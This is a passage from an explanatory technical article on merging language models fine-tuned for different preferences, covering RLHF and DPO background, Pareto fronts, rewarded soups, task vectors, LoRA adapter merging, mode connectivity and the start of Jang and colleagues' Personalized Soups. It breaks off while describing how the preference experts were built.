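# Merging models trained on different preferences: Personalized Soups, rewarded soups and their limits

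## Training a language model on more than one preference

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To serve people who want different things from a language model, developers fine-tune (train a little further) several copies of it, each on a different preference such as brevity, friendliness or harmlessness. They then average the copies' parameters in proportions that suit a particular user. For a user with other tastes, they only have to compute a new average instead of doing another training run, as the older approach requires. Researchers have tried this on language models since 2023, and the results depend a good deal on which preferences they combine.

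### How a model learns one preference

After pre-training, a language model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on example answers until it follows instructions. All later training starts from this instruction-tuned model, called the reference model. To train it towards answers people prefer, developers need to measure those preferences. Scores are a poor measure because people give them inconsistently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better.

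From such choices they train a reward model, a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks answer y₁ over answer y₂ depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out this assumption.

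P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have the same reward r, each is equally likely to be chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). For OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early large example, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

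The developers then tune the language model to earn high scores, with a charge for straying from the reference model. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation E is an average over prompts and π's answers to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over π's answers. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes π for moving away from π₀. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05, and lowered it to 0.0325 with its larger reward models.

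The penalty for drifting from the original model matters because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. Rafailov and colleagues note that without the penalty, the tuned model may also lose variety and collapse onto single high-scoring answers. However, the penalty applies to what the model writes, not to its parameters, so it does not guarantee that two copies trained on different rewards will have similar parameters.

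Two algorithms do most of this work. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the parameters in small steps towards answers that scored better than expected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without the sampling. It rests on the fact that the objective has an exact solution,

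π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Rearranging this formula gives a reward equal to β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues replace r with the log-ratio term in the reward model's loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Merging uses only the trained parameters, so it can take models from either algorithm.

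### What a single reward averages away

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a question about what causes the tides. One is two sentences long. The other is thorough: it brings in the Sun, explains spring and neap tides and mentions the shape of the coast. Sixty percent of annotators always pick the thorough answer and forty percent always pick the short one. A reward model that fits these choices scores the thorough answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Under the exact solution above with β = 0.05, this small lead multiplies the odds of the thorough answer by 1.5²⁰, about 3,300. A reference model that gave either answer equally often would become one that almost always gives the thorough one, so two in five users would almost always get the answer they like less. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

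Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalized Soups* that the standard method accounts only for the average annotator's preference. They train on opposed pairs of preferences, such as concise versus very informative responses. Disagreement is also common in practice. InstructGPT's labellers had passed a screening test and worked from the same detailed instructions, yet they agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The disagreement presumably reflects both carelessness and taste, and training one reward model on everyone's choices lumps the two together.

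### Preference weights and the Pareto front

The alternative is to keep the preferences apart. Developers train one reward model per objective, r₁ to rₙ, and describe a user by preference weights μ₁ to μₙ, non-negative numbers that sum to one and say how much the user cares about each objective. The weighted reward then stands in for the user's satisfaction:

R(μ) = μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + … + μₙrₙ

Someone who cares mostly about brevity might have μ = (0.8, 0.2). These weights reflect that person's priorities only if the rewards share a scale. The output ranges of reward models can differ widely, and Jang and colleagues describe putting them on one scale as a nontrivial problem.

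Take four invented models, with scores out of ten for brevity and completeness, and three users with different weights on the two.

| Model | Brevity | Completeness | R at μ = (0.8, 0.2) | R at μ = (0.5, 0.5) | R at μ = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

B beats C on both objectives, so B dominates C and no user has a reason to choose C. None of A, B and D dominates another, so these three form the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Each is the best choice for one of the three users in the table.

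Some models on a front would not rank top for any user. For example, a model that scored 4 on brevity and 6.5 on completeness would be on the front, because it would be briefer than D and more complete than B. But no weights would rank it top, because the straight line between B and D passes above it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues note in *Bone Soups* (2025) that maximising a weighted reward finds only the convex part of a front, the part that bulges outwards.

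To compare whole fronts, researchers compute the hypervolume. They choose a poor baseline point, here (0, 0), draw a rectangle from it to each model's scores, and measure the area that the rectangles cover together. For A, B and D, this area is 43. Adding C doesn't change it, because C's rectangle lies inside B's. Replacing B with C would reduce it to 32. Xie and colleagues report hypervolume this way, so higher is better. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

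### The cost of a model for every user

The direct way to serve a user is weighted-reward training, which tunes a separate model for that user with R(μ) in place of r in the objective. Papers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) or multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF). It is the usual baseline for methods that need less compute.

Users weight the objectives differently, and developers do not know those weights in advance, so they would have to train a model for every point on a grid of possible weights. With two objectives and steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 points, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With three objectives it has 66, with four 286, and with five 1,001. Each point requires a full run of reinforcement learning, which Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, describe as expensive and unstable, and adds one more model to store.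 A coarser grid would need fewer runs, but Rame and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor changes in preference shifted the solution significantly. For some of their own tasks, Rame and colleagues trained only the equal-weight model as a comparison, for computational reasons, so they had no trained models against which to check the rest of the front.

### Adding parameters instead of rewards

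Merging needs one training run per objective. Developers fine-tune an expert on each reward alone, which gives parameters θ₁ to θₙ, and for each user they form

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

In the basic method, the merging coefficients λ, which weight the models' parameters, are non-negative and sum to one. Five objectives now take five training runs instead of 1,001. Rame and colleagues call the resulting models rewarded soups, and Jang and colleagues apply the same formula to preferences that a user declares. The simplest choice is to set λ equal to μ, the weights that describe a person's preferences. Xie and colleagues treat λ and μ separately because the best λ for a person may differ from their μ.

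It helps to separate what an expert learned from what it started with. The update of expert i is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, its parameters minus those of the reference model; many papers call it a task vector. When the coefficients sum to one, the formula becomes

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the reference model, 0.54 in the brevity expert and 0.49 in the completeness expert. With λ = (0.7, 0.3), the merged value is 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.525, and the same calculation applies to every other parameter. Merging shrinks the updates as well as mixing them, because the model receives only 70 percent of the brevity expert's update and 30 percent of the completeness expert's. A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, so whether the merged model writes 70 percent as briefly has to be tested.

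Many experts are stored as small adapters rather than full copies of the model. In *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train its update as a product BA of two thin matrices. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, the size used in GPT-3, has 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. By adapting only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each GPT-3 variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred variants then need 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. Developers can add BA to W₀ before use, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

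Merging two adapters means computing λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplying gives a different result, because it adds cross terms such as B₁A₂ that combine matrices from different experts. Merging also complicates serving, because once developers have folded one user's mixture into the weights, they cannot easily process that user's requests in the same batch as requests that need another mixture. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for folded-in adapters generally.

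### From model soups to merged preferences

Averaging fine-tuned models began with a single objective. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and keep only the best version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the models instead. They fine-tuned 72 versions of the image model CLIP on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The best single version reached 80.38 percent accuracy, and the plain average of all 72 reached 79.97. A greedy soup, which adds a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.03. With a larger model, the greedy soup reached 90.94 percent, a record at the time.

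A soup also takes no more compute to run than one model, whereas an ensemble, which averages the outputs of k models, takes k times as much. Wortsman and colleagues favour a geometric explanation for why soups work, in which models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to end up in the same basin of low error, so the points between them have low error too.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) moved from one objective to several tasks by computing updates for eight image-classification tasks and adding them to the original model. Models built from pairs of updates kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on a single task, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2 percent. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by present standards, on toxic comments and subtracted that update from the original,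 which reduced the share of toxic output from 4.8 to 0.8 percent with little loss of fluency. Updates for different tasks were nearly at right angles to one another, which may be why they interfered with one another so little.

Crisostomi (2026) gives a more basic reason in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*. Under standard assumptions, an update approximates a gradient step, a move in the direction that reduces the error on its task. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so adding updates approximates a step of joint training on all the tasks.

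Preferences are harder to merge than tasks because they can conflict over the same answer. A model that recognises both traffic signs and satellite photographs never has to do both on one picture, but brevity and completeness apply to the same answer, and no parameters can fully satisfy both. Rame and colleagues average weights as model soups do, but they hold the hyperparameters fixed and vary the reward between runs instead. After training, they choose the averaging coefficients to suit the user. This serves users well only if four premises hold.

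1. Averaged weights still work. A point halfway between two good sets of parameters could be a bad one, and for networks trained from scratch it often is. The hope is that experts from a shared reference model stay close enough for every mixture to be usable.

2. The averages include the best compromises. A merged model can work perfectly well and still fall short of what weighted-reward training would have reached for the same user.

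3. A few weights can describe a user. Somebody who wants two sentences about the tides and two pages about a diagnosis has no single μ.

4. Abilities that no reward measured survive. Rewards for brevity and friendliness do not score arithmetic or code, so a merged model could get worse at both while its place on the Pareto front stayed exactly where it was.

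## Averaging the weights of models trained on different rewards

In 2023 Rame and colleagues tested the first premise, that a model with averaged weights still works, on language models, image captioners, an image generator and a simulated humanoid. The averaged models mostly worked, but they did worse when the rewards opposed each other. Later papers describe several other ways to make them fail.

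### The recipe and its two hypotheses

A rewarded soup takes three steps. First, developers use reinforcement learning to train one expert for each reward, all from the same reference model. The runs exchange no data, so they can happen on separate machines or at different times. Second, developers choose the merging coefficients λ. Rame and colleagues draw many sets of coefficients at random, build the averaged model for each set, generate answers to some validation prompts, and keep the set whose answers score highest on the user's reward. This requires some text generation but no training. Third, developers deploy the single averaged model built with the chosen coefficients.

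Two working hypotheses have to hold for this to serve users well. The first applies to every reward k and every choice of λ:

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ)

The left side is the merged model's score on reward k, and the right side is the experts' scores mixed in the same proportions. Take models A and D from the invented example above as the experts, with brevity and completeness scores of (9, 1) and (2, 8). A half-and-half merge has to score at least the average of the two, which is 5.5 on brevity and 4.5 on completeness. A merge that scored (6, 6), like model B, would meet this condition, but one that scored (5, 4), like model C, would fall short on both rewards.

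Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity, where a mode is a set of weights at which training has settled. Most earlier work on it used a single loss, a measure of error. Crisostomi defines the loss barrier between two trained models as the highest loss on the straight line between them, minus the average of the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is zero, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average of the two models' losses. Rame and colleagues extend the idea from one loss to several rewards.

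The second hypothesis is that the averages, taken over all λ, cover the Pareto front, so that some λ gives the compromise a user would like best. Better data or a better algorithm could always raise the scores, so the front here includes only models that the same training procedure could have produced. In practice, Rame and colleagues compare the soup with weighted-reward training and keep everything else the same. The first hypothesis can hold while the second fails. For example, if the best merge scores (6, 6) and weighted-reward training reaches (7, 7), averaging has worked but missed the best compromise. Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights, but they rely on experiments for real networks.

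### Why a straight line can work

A network multiplies its weights together and passes the results through curved functions, so moving its weights in a straight line does not generally move its outputs in a straight line. But any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, and Rame and colleagues use this fact in an argument adapted from earlier work on weight averaging.

Let f(θ) be one output of the model for a given prompt, such as the score it gives to one candidate for the next word. Let d = θ₂ − θ₁ be the difference between two experts, and let θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ be the merged model. To get from the merged model to the first expert, we take a step of −λd. To get to the second, we take a step of (1 − λ)d. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that the output changes in proportion to the step:

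f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ(λ)) − λ g·d

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ(λ)) + (1 − λ) g·d

Here g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each parameter. Now multiply the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, and add them. The slope terms become −λ(1 − λ) g·d and +λ(1 − λ) g·d, which cancel:

(1 − λ)f(θ₁) + λf(θ₂) ≈ f(θ(λ))

The left side is the output of an ensemble of the two experts, so the merged model behaves roughly as that ensemble would.

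This approximation ignores curvature. The largest term it leaves out, which is the gap between the ensemble and the merged model, is

½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the output bends. The factor λ(1 − λ) is largest at λ = 0.5, so even mixtures carry the most risk. The rest grows with the square of the distance between the experts, so if they move twice as far apart in the same direction, the error is four times as large. It also depends on how sharply the output bends in that particular direction. Two experts can be far apart and still merge well if the output is nearly flat between them.

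Suppose a toy model has two parameters, q and k, and its output is q × k. One expert has q = 2 and k = 3, so its output is 6. The other has q = 2.2 and k = 3.1, so its output is 6.82. An ensemble averages the two outputs and gives 6.41. The merged model averages the parameters instead, so it has q = 2.1 and k = 3.05 and gives 6.405, which differs from the ensemble by 0.005. If the second expert is twice as far from the first, at q = 2.4 and k = 3.2, the ensemble gives 6.84 and the merged model gives 6.82. The difference is now 0.02, four times as large.

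Even when the experts are close, the argument shows only that merging resembles ensembling, not that the ensemble writes good answers. In Rame and colleagues' captioning experiments, the ensemble scored somewhat better than the merged model. The argument also covers only one output at a time, while a written answer is a long sequence of word choices. A small error in an early choice can change the rest of the text, so short answers are an easier test than long ones.

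### Results on language models

The language-model experiments used an easier setting. Rame and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, instruction-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. They trained LoRA adapters on it with PPO, usually with two reward models per task. The model wrote only 16 to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one sentence. Training took two passes over the data for news summaries and one for each other task.

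For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. On both summarisation datasets, the merged models' scores lay above the straight line between the experts' scores, as the first hypothesis requires. Rame and colleagues tested the second hypothesis by training a series of models on weighted rewards and comparing their front with the merged models' front. The measure was a version of hypervolume in which lower is better. They ran the same comparison for image captions.

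| Task | Rewards | Rewarded soup | Weighted-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news summaries | completeness, faithfulness | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | completeness, faithfulness | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| COCO image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The areas depend on the scale of the rewards, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Weighted-reward training did about 8 percent better on Reuters, the soup did about 1 percent better on Reddit, and the two tied on captions. The soup needed two training runs for each of these fronts. The authors estimate that weighted-reward training needs far more than two runs to match the soup on average across users with every possible weighting of two rewards.

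One example is a news article about mobs in Malawi that hunted supposed vampires. The completeness expert's summary included the killings and the areas that the United Nations and the US embassy had put off limits. The faithfulness expert's entire summary was "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As λ moves from the first expert to the second, the summaries lose details a few at a time but stay grammatical, and a perplexity check also showed no loss of fluency. Several of the longer summaries break off mid-sentence, presumably at the length limit.

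Rame and colleagues also merged experts for technical questions from Stack Exchange, for movie reviews and for a helpful assistant. For comparison on these tasks, they trained only one model on equally weighted rewards, and the soup's front passed through roughly the same point. For the assistant, they also averaged four experts, each trained on a different reward model. These are mild tests of conflicting preferences. The reward models for the question-answering and assistant tasks differ in architecture and training, but all of them score whether an answer is adequate, so experts trained on them probably learned similar things.

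Because longer training might push the experts' weights apart, Rame and colleagues doubled it, to four passes for news summaries and twelve for captions, and plotted the front at several points during training. The soups still performed well. They concluded that connectivity requires only a shared pre-trained starting point, but later work has not supported this.

### Captions, images and a running humanoid

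The captioning experiments started from a model that already led on COCO, a standard set of photographs with human-written captions. Both rewards in the table count words that a generated caption shares with the human ones. BLEU1 penalises words that the human captions lack, and ROUGE penalises leaving out words that they contain. Rame and colleagues also averaged five models, each specialised in a different metric. The averaged model beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting model's developers had already optimised. The first hypothesis held each time they repeated the training with other random seeds. Averaging pairs of experts trained on the same reward, as in a model soup, covered only a small part of the front, so the range of compromises comes from varying the reward.

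For image generation, they used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models that score beauty. The ava reward model was trained on ratings of photographs, and cafe on a mixture of real-life and manga images. For each reward, they generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half, and fine-tuned a tenth of the diffusion model's weights on the rest, giving higher-scoring images more influence. The soup gave a better front than weighted-reward training. Mixtures with 10 or 20 percent of the cafe expert even scored higher on the ava reward than the pure ava expert. They speculate that averaging also smooths out some of the randomness of individual runs, which is the usual benefit of a model soup.

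In the humanoid experiment, a controller learns to run in a physics simulator. Its reward is speed minus a penalty for effort. Rame and colleagues first trained one controller with a small penalty, then fine-tuned it into a risky expert with no penalty and a cautious one with a full penalty. The merged controllers did better than the straight line between the two experts' results, but a controller trained with half the full penalty did slightly better still.

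In a further experiment, the model had to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, with separate experts for small, medium and large objects. Neither training on all three rewards at once nor averaging the experts evenly improved much on the starting model. A user who cares mostly about small objects could still gain by giving the small-object expert more weight. Experts trained by reinforcement learning also merged much better than experts trained on each size by ordinary supervised learning.

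### Opposed rewards and distance

The soup did worst when training on one reward lowered the others. METEOR is a captioning metric that gives credit for synonyms, and training on it alone made the other metrics worse. When Rame and colleagues paired it with BLEU1, weighted-reward training beat the soup. When they paired BLEU4 with ROUGE, which are more alike, the soup did clearly better than weighted-reward training.

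A similar failure appeared in image generation with a third reward, a detector that scores how likely an image is to be safe for work. The detector flags blurry or poor images less often, so it partly rewards bad images, while the other two rewards, ava and cafe, favor good ones. With all three rewards, weighted-reward training scored higher than the soup.

Their explanation, which they offer as an intuition, is that opposed rewards pull the weights further apart, which may break the connection between them. This fits the Taylor argument, where the error grows with the square of the distance. It also fits their result in captioning, where the front improved when they trained one model on the equal-weight reward and interpolated between it and each expert. A model in the middle roughly halves the distance that each average has to span, which would cut the neglected term to about a quarter.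 Each such model requires another training run, which offsets some of the training that the soup saves.

Distance also matters when a negative coefficient takes the merged model past one end of the line between the experts. Developers might want this to push a reward down, and Rame and colleagues found that it can work for captions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, tried larger steps with two experts trained with a form of DPO, one on preferences for better answers and one on preferences for safer ones. With coefficients of 2 and −1, the merged model still wrote readable text. With 3 and −2, it repeated a single word over and over. Between the experts, the factor λ(1 − λ) peaks at 0.25 at the midpoint, but its absolute value is 2 at the first of these points and 6 at the second. If the curvature stays the same, the neglected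 term there can be 8 and 24 times as large as at the midpoint.

### Why the experts need a shared start

Two networks that start from different random weights rarely merge well, even if they learn the same task from the same data. One reason is that the order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary. Crisostomi shows algebraically that if we shuffle one layer's neurons and rearrange the next layer's incoming weights to match, the network still computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and independent runs end up with different ones, so averaging their weights mixes neurons that detect different things.

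Sharing the random starting weights is not always enough either. Crisostomi describes experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the data in a different order. Copies of standard vision networks became linearly connected only if they had first shared an early stretch of training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers commonly see linear connectivity when two models share this early training or when the neurons of one are reordered to match the other. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise notes that straight-line interpolation typically fails on raw weights but often works once researchers account for symmetries such as neuron order.

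Preference experts share all of pre-training and instruction tuning, far more than an early stretch of training, and by then the neurons have settled into their roles. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested how well averaging weights works in 18 models. It trained each model twice on the same behaviour, such as following a made-up rule, with different random seeds, and scored five points on the line between the two results. At the worst point between the ends, the models kept a median of 98 percent of what training had gained. Another test merged pairs of models that had learned to answer in a given language, one from example answers and the other from a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). At every midpoint, the merged model used the right language more than 87 percent of the time. But both experts in each pair had the same goal, so merging them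 is easier than merging models trained on different rewards.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out that a shared starting point makes connectivity likely but does not guarantee it. Training the models with different methods can break it. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on one base model with several methods, then measured the mixtures' loss on correct answers to school maths problems, where a higher loss means the model gives those answers a lower probability. Between the supervised expert and one from offline GRPO, a reinforcement learning method run here on stored answers, the loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93. Between a DPO expert and one from a method called RIFT, it climbed sharply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 8.64. Part of this comes from the measure, because the DPO expert writes much longer reasoning before it answers, but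 the paper concludes that interpolation destroys the solution even after allowing for length. Experts for merging can come from PPO or from DPO, but combining one of each is riskier than the recipe suggests.

### Flipping signs in an attention layer

Besides neuron order, models have a symmetry in their attention layers. An attention layer uses a weight matrix Q to compute a query vector for each token and a matrix K to compute a key vector. The product of one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. Reversing the sign of every entry in both matrices leaves each product unchanged, since (−q)(−k) = qk, so the model writes exactly the same text.

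Averaging can therefore fail even when two experts give the same output. In the toy model above, an expert with q = 2 and k = 3 outputs 6, and so does its mirror image with q = −2 and k = −3. Averaging their weights sets both parameters to zero, so the merged model outputs 0. The Taylor formula gives the same error of 6, because the two experts are so far apart that the neglected term is as large as the output. In a real attention layer, this merge would set all the attention scores to zero and spread attention evenly over every token.

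Shi and colleagues tested this on two T5-large models that they had tuned for relevance and factuality. Merging worked about as well as their own method, which combines the models' predictions. They then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model. This changed none of the model's answers, but merging now did noticeably worse than their method. The case is artificial, because ordinary fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip every sign in a matrix, but it shows that developers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it will merge well.

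### Averaging adapters by their factors

Software can create a similar problem by itself if it merges LoRA adapters carelessly. The correct merge adds the products BA, but it is tempting to average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, because the result is again a small adapter of the same shape. For two experts with equal coefficients, this gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

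The correct average is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the B and A matrices separately and then multiplying them halves each expert's contribution again and adds two cross terms, which pair one expert's B with the other's A. Neither expert was trained with those pairs.

Suppose two experts each have a rank-1 adapter for a 2 × 2 weight matrix. In the first expert, B₁ is the column (1, 0) and A₁ is the row (1, 0). In the second, B₂ is the column (0, 1) and A₂ is the row (0, 1).

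| Update | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| B₁A₁, first expert | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B₂A₂, second expert | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Correct merge | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Factors averaged separately | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The correct merge turns the input (1, 0) into (0.5, 0). The faulty one turns it into (0.25, 0.25), so half of the signal goes to the second output, which the first expert did not change. For the input (1, −1), the correct merge gives (0.5, −0.5) and the faulty one gives (0, 0).

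The sign problem also occurs here. Reversing the signs of both B and A leaves BA unchanged, so two adapters with identical updates can have factors that average to zero. The error disappears if both experts have the same A, because (½B₁ + ½B₂)A is then exactly the correct merge. Experts come close to this if their A matrices started from the same random numbers and barely moved. The correct merge of two rank-r adapters can have rank 2r, so it may not fit into an adapter of the original size. Developers can stack the factors into a wider adapter or add the merged update directly to the full weights.

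### Experts from long reinforcement learning runs

The rewarded-soup experts came from short runs, but developers now train models for much longer, often with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Such runs may move experts too far apart to average. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the weights moved along nearly straight paths during this kind of training, in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If a run keeps going in one direction, shrinking its update is much like stopping it earlier, which should be harmless. But two experts that move steadily in different directions keep getting further apart, and the neglected term grows with the square of the distance between them.

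How much skill models lose when merged depends on how they were trained. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, trained two sets of experts from the same Llama-3.1-8B model, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Each set covered maths, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. They then merged the experts in pairs and measured how much of its own skill each one lost. Under plain averaging, the supervised experts lost 16 percent of their maths score and 23 percent of their instruction-following score, while the GRPO experts lost 3.9 and 6.2 percent. On logic puzzles the losses were large in both sets, at 65 percent for the supervised experts and 56 percent for the GRPO experts.

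Their explanation starts with the length of the updates. For maths, the supervised update had a length of 6.50 and the reinforcement learning update 0.78. If the curvature were the same, the neglected term would be about seventy times smaller for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which need smaller corrections than answers from another source. It also scales each update by how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. These differences shrink as the model improves, so the updates do too, while supervised training has no such scaling.

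The direction of the weight change also mattered. Ren and colleagues moved each expert's weights towards those of the merged model and, in a separate test, the same distance in a random direction. The random move did little harm to either kind of expert, but the move towards the merged model hurt the supervised experts and left the others nearly unchanged.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found the opposite. They downloaded public models that different projects had trained from the same base and averaged them in pairs. The table gives the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The base model scored 71.5 percent.

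| Pair | Training | Each model | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | reinforcement learning | 72.5 and 80.1 | 63.0 |
| MATH-RL and GPG | reinforcement learning | 72.5 and 77.6 | 63.3 |
| Oat-Zero and GPG | reinforcement learning | 80.1 and 77.6 | 60.8 |
| Aryabhata and Satori-SFT | supervised | 71.5 and 45.5 | 71.9 |

Every average of two models trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the base model they both started from. Diluting two useful updates might move a model back towards the base but would not normally take it below, so these updates damaged each other. Coding ability was even more easily damaged. When Wu and colleagues averaged a smaller maths model with a coding model, the result scored 15 percent on the coding test HumanEval, compared with 37 percent for the coding model and 33 percent for the maths model.

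Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to how training changed the parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning left between 47 and 86 percent of the parameters unchanged, while supervised training left 2 to 22 percent unchanged. The updates from different runs were nearly at right angles to each other. They think that each run finds its own narrow shortcut to the right answers, and that averaging two shortcuts doesn't produce one that works.

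Nearly perpendicular updates alone cannot be the cause, because other experts with such updates merge well. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train specialists on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The specialists' updates were close to perpendicular, yet the merged model matched one trained on all the tasks together, within the noise of the test. However, *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) found that the usual merging methods fall short for agents trained by reinforcement learning to write code, use tools and remember long contexts.

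The disagreement more likely comes from how the experts were trained. Ren and colleagues trained all of theirs in one project, with the same algorithm for each pair. Wu and colleagues merged models that had been trained with different algorithms and settings, and they acknowledge that matched pairs for a controlled comparison were hard to find. The two teams also used different base models. Preference experts are usually more like Ren and colleagues' models, since one developer trains them all and changes only the reward. But none of these 2026 experiments used rewards for conflicting preferences, so they do not settle whether a model trained at length for brevity would merge with one trained at length for completeness.

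Developers can test their own experts without further training by building a few mixtures for each pair and scoring them on both rewards. Five experts make ten pairs. One mixture per pair is not enough, because the barrier between the RIFT and DPO experts rose only past the midpoint.

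## Personalized Soups: combining preferences a user has declared

In October 2023, Jang and colleagues introduced Personalized Soups, which they tested on conflicting preferences and on longer answers than those used to test rewarded soups. Users state what kind of answer they want, and the developer merges the expert models that match. On average, this worked better than prompting or ordinary training. Human evaluations and those by OpenAI's GPT-4 differed on whether it also beat a single model trained on every combination of preferences.

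### Six preferences and eight users

The preferences come in three opposed pairs. Each is a short written instruction about the kind of answer to give.

| Dimension | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | an elementary school student can easily understand it | only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | concise and to the point | very informative, with all the background |
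| Style | friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | unfriendly |

A user picks one preference from each of three pairs, which gives eight possible users. One wants elementary, concise and friendly answers, and another wants expert, informative and unfriendly ones. The unfriendly trait gives friendliness a clear opposite, though probably few people want an unfriendly assistant. Each user cares equally about three of the six preferences and ignores the other three, so nobody can ask for a fairly concise answer.

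The design also never combines opposite preferences. None of the eight users wants answers that are both concise and very informative, so no merged model averages the concise expert with the informative one. This excludes the most clearly opposed rewards, on which rewarded soups did worst. Milder conflicts remain, because it is hard to be funny in very few words or to give all the background to a child.

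### Building the experts

All the models started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, one of the datasets used to instruction-tune Tulu. For each preference, they added its instruction to the prompts and had Tulu-30B write two answers to each prompt. GPT-4 then picked the answer that fitted the preference better, so no person labelled any of the training data.

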